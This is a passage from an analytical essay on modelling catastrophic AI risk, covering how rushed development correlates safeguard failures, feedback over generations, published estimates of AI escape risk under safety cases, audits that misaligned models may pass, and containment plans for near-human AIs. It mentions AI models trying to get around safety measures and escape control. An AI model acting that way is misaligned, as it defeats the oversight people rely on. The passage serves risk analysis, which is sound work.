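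and the chance of harm at least once in four generations is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%.

Now suppose that half of all projects are always rushed. Their tests miss a flaw with probability 0.8, and their staff fail to act with probability 0.8. In the other half, both probabilities are 0.2. Both probabilities still average 0.5 across all projects.

| Project | Tests miss the flaw | Staff fail to act | Harm per generation | Harm over four generations |
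|---|---|---|---|---|
| All projects alike | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% | 18.5% |
| Rushed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 12.8% | 42% |
| Not rushed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Half rushed, half not | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 6.8% | 22.7% |

The overall risk rises even though no average has changed, because haste makes the two failures more likely to happen together. Of the flaws that tests miss, 80% are in rushed projects, where staff fail to act 80% of the time, compared with 20% in other projects. The chance that staff fail to act on a missed flaw is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, rather than the average of 0.5. Multiplying the two averages would be right only if staff were equally likely to act whether or not the tests had missed the flaw.

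The increase from 18.5% to 22.7% is modest compared with the roughly thirteenfold difference between the two kinds of project. An analyst advising one company would therefore gain more from finding out whether it is rushed than from a more precise industry average.

This matters more when there are several companies and a catastrophe at any of them would affect everyone. With two rushed companies and two careful ones, the chance that at least one does harm over four generations is 69%, if they fail independently. Making both careful companies perfect lowers it only to 67%, but making one rushed company careful lowers it to 47%.

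### What a common cause does to extra safeguards

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues that a plan should still work when some of its conditions fail, and that each part of the plan should have this kind of backup too. It cites Google's safety plan as an example with some breadth, because Google tries to stop a model from pursuing misaligned goals and also tries to limit the harm if that doesn't work.

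Having many safeguards helps, but less than it appears to if one cause weakens them all. The next table extends the example to a case where each safeguard still fails half the time on average, but with probability 0.8 in rushed projects and 0.2 in the others.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if half of projects are rushed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 34% |
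| 3 | 12.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 6% | 21% |

The fourth safeguard removes only about a fifth of the remaining risk, because most of that risk comes from rushed projects, where this safeguard, like the others, is weak. An analyst who assumed that the safeguards fail independently would think it removed half.

A safeguard is worth more if haste doesn't weaken it. Suppose outside reviewers miss 70% of the flaws that get past a company's tests, a worse rate than the average company's own testers. If they miss the same share at every company, they lower the four-generation risk of a rushed project from 42% to 31%, and that of a careful project from about 3% to 2%. The rushed company benefits far more, but it may also be the most likely to give reviewers only three days and a redacted report, in which case haste would weaken the outside review as well as the company's own tests.

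Whether haste raises the overall risk depends on the logic gates. In the worked example each safeguard is a backup, so harm requires both to fail. The earlier formula, *a* × (1 − *n* × *t*), describes a chain in which somebody must notice the flaw and somebody must then stop the work, so either failure is enough to cause harm. With the same numbers, a chain gives a risk of 15% per generation if all projects are alike. If half are rushed, the risk is 19.2% for those and 7.2% for the others, an average of 13.2%. The average falls because the failures are now concentrated in the same projects, and a second failure in a project adds no further risk. A rushed project is riskier in both versions, but an analyst who automatically adds a penalty for common causes to an industry-wide estimate will sometimes correct it in the wrong direction.

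### Feedback over time

In the worked example, a project stays rushed or careful for all four generations. Real companies may switch between the two, because they respond to what happens to them. A fault tree like ASI-PATH can't represent those responses because it doesn't show how the outcome of one generation affects the next.

Suppose that at two companies, testing and acting each start with a failure probability of 0.5. Managers at the first company relax after each generation without an accident, as NASA's managers did after each safe return, and both probabilities rise by 0.1 per generation. Staff at the second company study near misses, and both probabilities fall by 0.1 per generation. The risk in the first generation is 5% at both companies, so an analyst who measured it then would see no difference. Over four generations, the risk is 31% at the first company and 10% at the second.

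AI development adds a feedback loop of its own. Each generation of AI writes more of the code for the next, so reviewers have more to check and may catch a smaller share of the flaws unless the company adds reviewers or the AI gets better at reviewing. A successful release can also bring in customers, who then expect the next one on time. To represent either loop, a model of the development process has to carry values forward, so that the number of changes per reviewer in one generation affects the chance of missing a flaw in the next.

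An analyst can learn only a little from a company's record. In the example with permanently rushed projects, a project picked at random has a 50% chance of being rushed, and after four generations without harm the chance is still 37%. The analyst would probably find out sooner whether a project is rushed by looking at how often the company cut its planned testing time.

### Published estimates of risk by effort

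The published figures on how risk varies with a developer's effort are mostly targets or judgements. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, describes four situations, drawing on conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, his colleague at the nonprofit Redwood Research:

- A developer works to a "safety case", a standard of caution that would leave little overall risk if every developer met it.
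- A reasonable developer is in a great hurry.
- A developer in a hurry is also incompetent at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it.
- A developer is in an existential war and doesn't care whether the enemy or an AI wins.

Only the safety case comes with numbers. Shlegeris takes it to mean less than a 1% chance that the developer's AIs escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% if a model tries fairly hard to get around the safety measures. If escapes happen only when a model tries, a developer exactly at both limits assumes at most a one-in-five chance that its model will try. These are standards to aim for, and he doubts companies under competitive pressure will hold themselves to them.

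His title refers to the unreasonable developer in a hurry, where perhaps ten employees take the danger seriously. He thinks they could substantially reduce the risk if they chose measures that needed few resources and made nobody else's work harder, and he sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. A commenter with experience at Google replied that almost every useful measure affects other people's work, and guessed that the group would get 0.3%. But the commenter thought that checking records of internal use after the fact might still be feasible. They disagree about how companies work, so someone could test their views by recording which measures small safety teams propose and which are still in place six months later.

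Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts possible futures by how strong the will to reduce the danger is, and *AI 2040* also uses letters for its plans. Plan A is a deal between the United States and China to slow down. In Plan B the United States sabotages China's projects, in Plan C the leader spends some of its lead on safety, and in Plan D everyone races. Timewell reports that *AI 2040* gives Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening and Plan D, the most likely, 25–50%. An analyst needs these probabilities of conduct as well as the probability of catastrophe under each plan, because the risk under excellent conduct is a poor guide to the future if excellent conduct is unlikely.

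The model of three racing companies described earlier does connect conduct to catastrophe. But its starting risk is an input from a scenario, so the model is more useful for estimating how far the risk would fall with better conduct than for estimating the level of risk.

More delay doesn't always reduce risk. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains why the plan aims to finish within a decade or two. The treaty might collapse, as arms control agreements have. The two countries could track about 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest might produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than ten years. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms would also let more groups build one in secret. A model that assumes every extra year of caution lowers risk would therefore be wrong in this scenario, although none of these dangers is a reason to avoid a delay of weeks or months.

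### Whether present practice could be enough

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an ASI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On this view, better tests and faster escalation at today's companies would make almost no difference. Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* he suggests that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but he claims that nobody has that textbook or can write it in the time available.

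He pictures the chance of success as a logistic curve, which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top. A standard version is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

where *x* stands for the overall quality of the project. Raising *x* from −6 to −5 lifts the chance of success from 0.2% to 0.7%. The same improvement from −1 to 0 lifts it from 27% to 50%. In 2017 Yudkowsky put both OpenAI and DeepMind at the bottom for alignment mindset. He guessed that DeepMind might begin to leave the floor of the curve if it closed off its research, secured it, somehow gained the right mindset and put trustworthy people in command.

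The risk that a model is misaligned despite passing its audits depends heavily on how difficult alignment is. Under a plan by researchers at Anthropic, staff would audit a model repeatedly during training with many methods at once. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again, until the model appeared well aligned. Suppose each attempt produces a dangerous flaw with probability 0.2, and the audits catch half of these flaws and never raise a false alarm. Then 11% of the models that finally pass have the flaw. If alignment is so hard that 90% of attempts produce the flaw, 82% of the models that pass have it, even though the audits are equally good. If attempts kept failing in consistent ways, the researchers would change plans or try to explain why alignment looks intractable.

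Supporters of a controlled slowdown reply that nobody has to align a superintelligence at the first attempt. Plan A, as Alexander describes it, would pause development once AIs are about as capable as the best human experts and keep them in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Other AIs and people would monitor the contained AIs, and humanity would spend about ten years using them to solve alignment. Alexander accepts that this containment would fail against a true superintelligence, which is why the plan rules out building one during those years.

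In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic puts the chance of extinction, or of losing any real control over the future, at 98% if the major laboratories continue much as they do now, and thinks that regulating research while letting it continue barely lowers the risk. Kokotajlo replies that an indefinite halt, the scenario's Plan S, is a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

The slowdown's supporters have the better case about AIs near human ability, because people can test their containment by attacking it themselves. Neither side has direct evidence about the step to superintelligence. The accidental penalties on written reasoning could mean that present companies are far from ready, but they are equally consistent with the view that a few weeks of ordinary care would have helped.

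Even a convinced pessimist's model of the development process has to represent how the organisation behaves. Yudkowsky's six dimensions are largely about such behaviour, which also includes choosing not to train an AI system. If every attempt to build ASI with present methods ends in catastrophe, the power to stop is the most important variable in the model, and test quality matters mainly because someone might decide to stop because of the results.

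An analyst who is unsure whether the pessimistic view is right can assign it a probability. Suppose it has a 40% chance of being right, in which case the risk is 95% however well a company behaves, and the worked example has a 60% chance of being right. The total risk is then 63% for a rushed project and 40% for a careful one. Careful conduct still removes 23 percentage points of risk, but a careful company that looked only at the worked example would believe its risk was 3% instead of 40%.

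### What incident data could supply

Companies already produce much of the data that such a model needs, though they publish little of it.

| Variable | Records that would help | What still rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| How often dangerous flaws arise | Errors found per training run | Flaws that nobody has found, and new kinds in more capable models |
| Whether staff notice in time | Planted flaws caught, and time from error to discovery | Whether a real flaw would be better hidden than a planted one |
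| Whether outsiders notice | Errors they find after staff have finished | What lies in the records they can't see |
| Whether the work stops in time | Hours from alert to shutdown, in incidents and drills | Whether leaders would abandon a very valuable run on ambiguous evidence |
| Schedule pressure | Planned and actual testing time | How strongly it affects the other variables |
| Theft or leakage | Results of simulated break-ins | The skill of a determined government |
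| Whether an unstopped flaw ends in catastrophe | None, since no such catastrophe has happened | The whole estimate |

Barrett and Baum explain how to combine records with judgement. An expert can express an opinion about a yes-or-no event as an imaginary record, which the analyst updates as real cases come in. The expert must choose the size of that record, which reveals how much evidence it would take to change the expert's mind. Suppose an expert's view of whether staff stop dangerous runs in time is worth two successes in four trials. The company then has 20 serious alerts, and staff stop the run in time on 14 of them. The updated estimate is 16 out of 24, or 67%. If the expert had been as confident as someone who had seen 20 successes in 40 trials, the updated estimate would be 34 out of 60, or 57%.

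Analysts need to ask different questions about links between variables. Koessler and Schuett recommend that companies consider cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how likely the contributing events are and how they affect one another. In the worked example, an analyst would ask how likely the tests are to miss a flaw when the run is behind schedule, then ask the same about a run that is on time. Asking only for the average would give the 0.5 that hid the common cause. A company with good records could check the answers by comparing its late runs with its on-time ones.

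Some of the gaps are easier to close than others. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems that lack a scientific consensus from those where people broadly agree on what to do but haven't done it. The missing response times are closer to the second kind, since any company with a paging system could measure them this month and a regulator could collect them in a standard form. Better record-keeping would not show whether a model would try to escape human control, because there is no settled way to measure that.

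The probability that an unstopped flaw ends in catastrophe will remain a judgement. Every estimate of total risk scales with it, but it matters less for comparing projects. If only one unstopped flaw in 100 led to catastrophe, the four-generation risk in the worked example would fall to about 0.5% for a rushed project and 0.03% for a careful one, but the rushed project would still be about sixteen times as dangerous. The comparison would change if haste also made each flaw more dangerous, or if a company was careful with its early models and rushed the most capable one.
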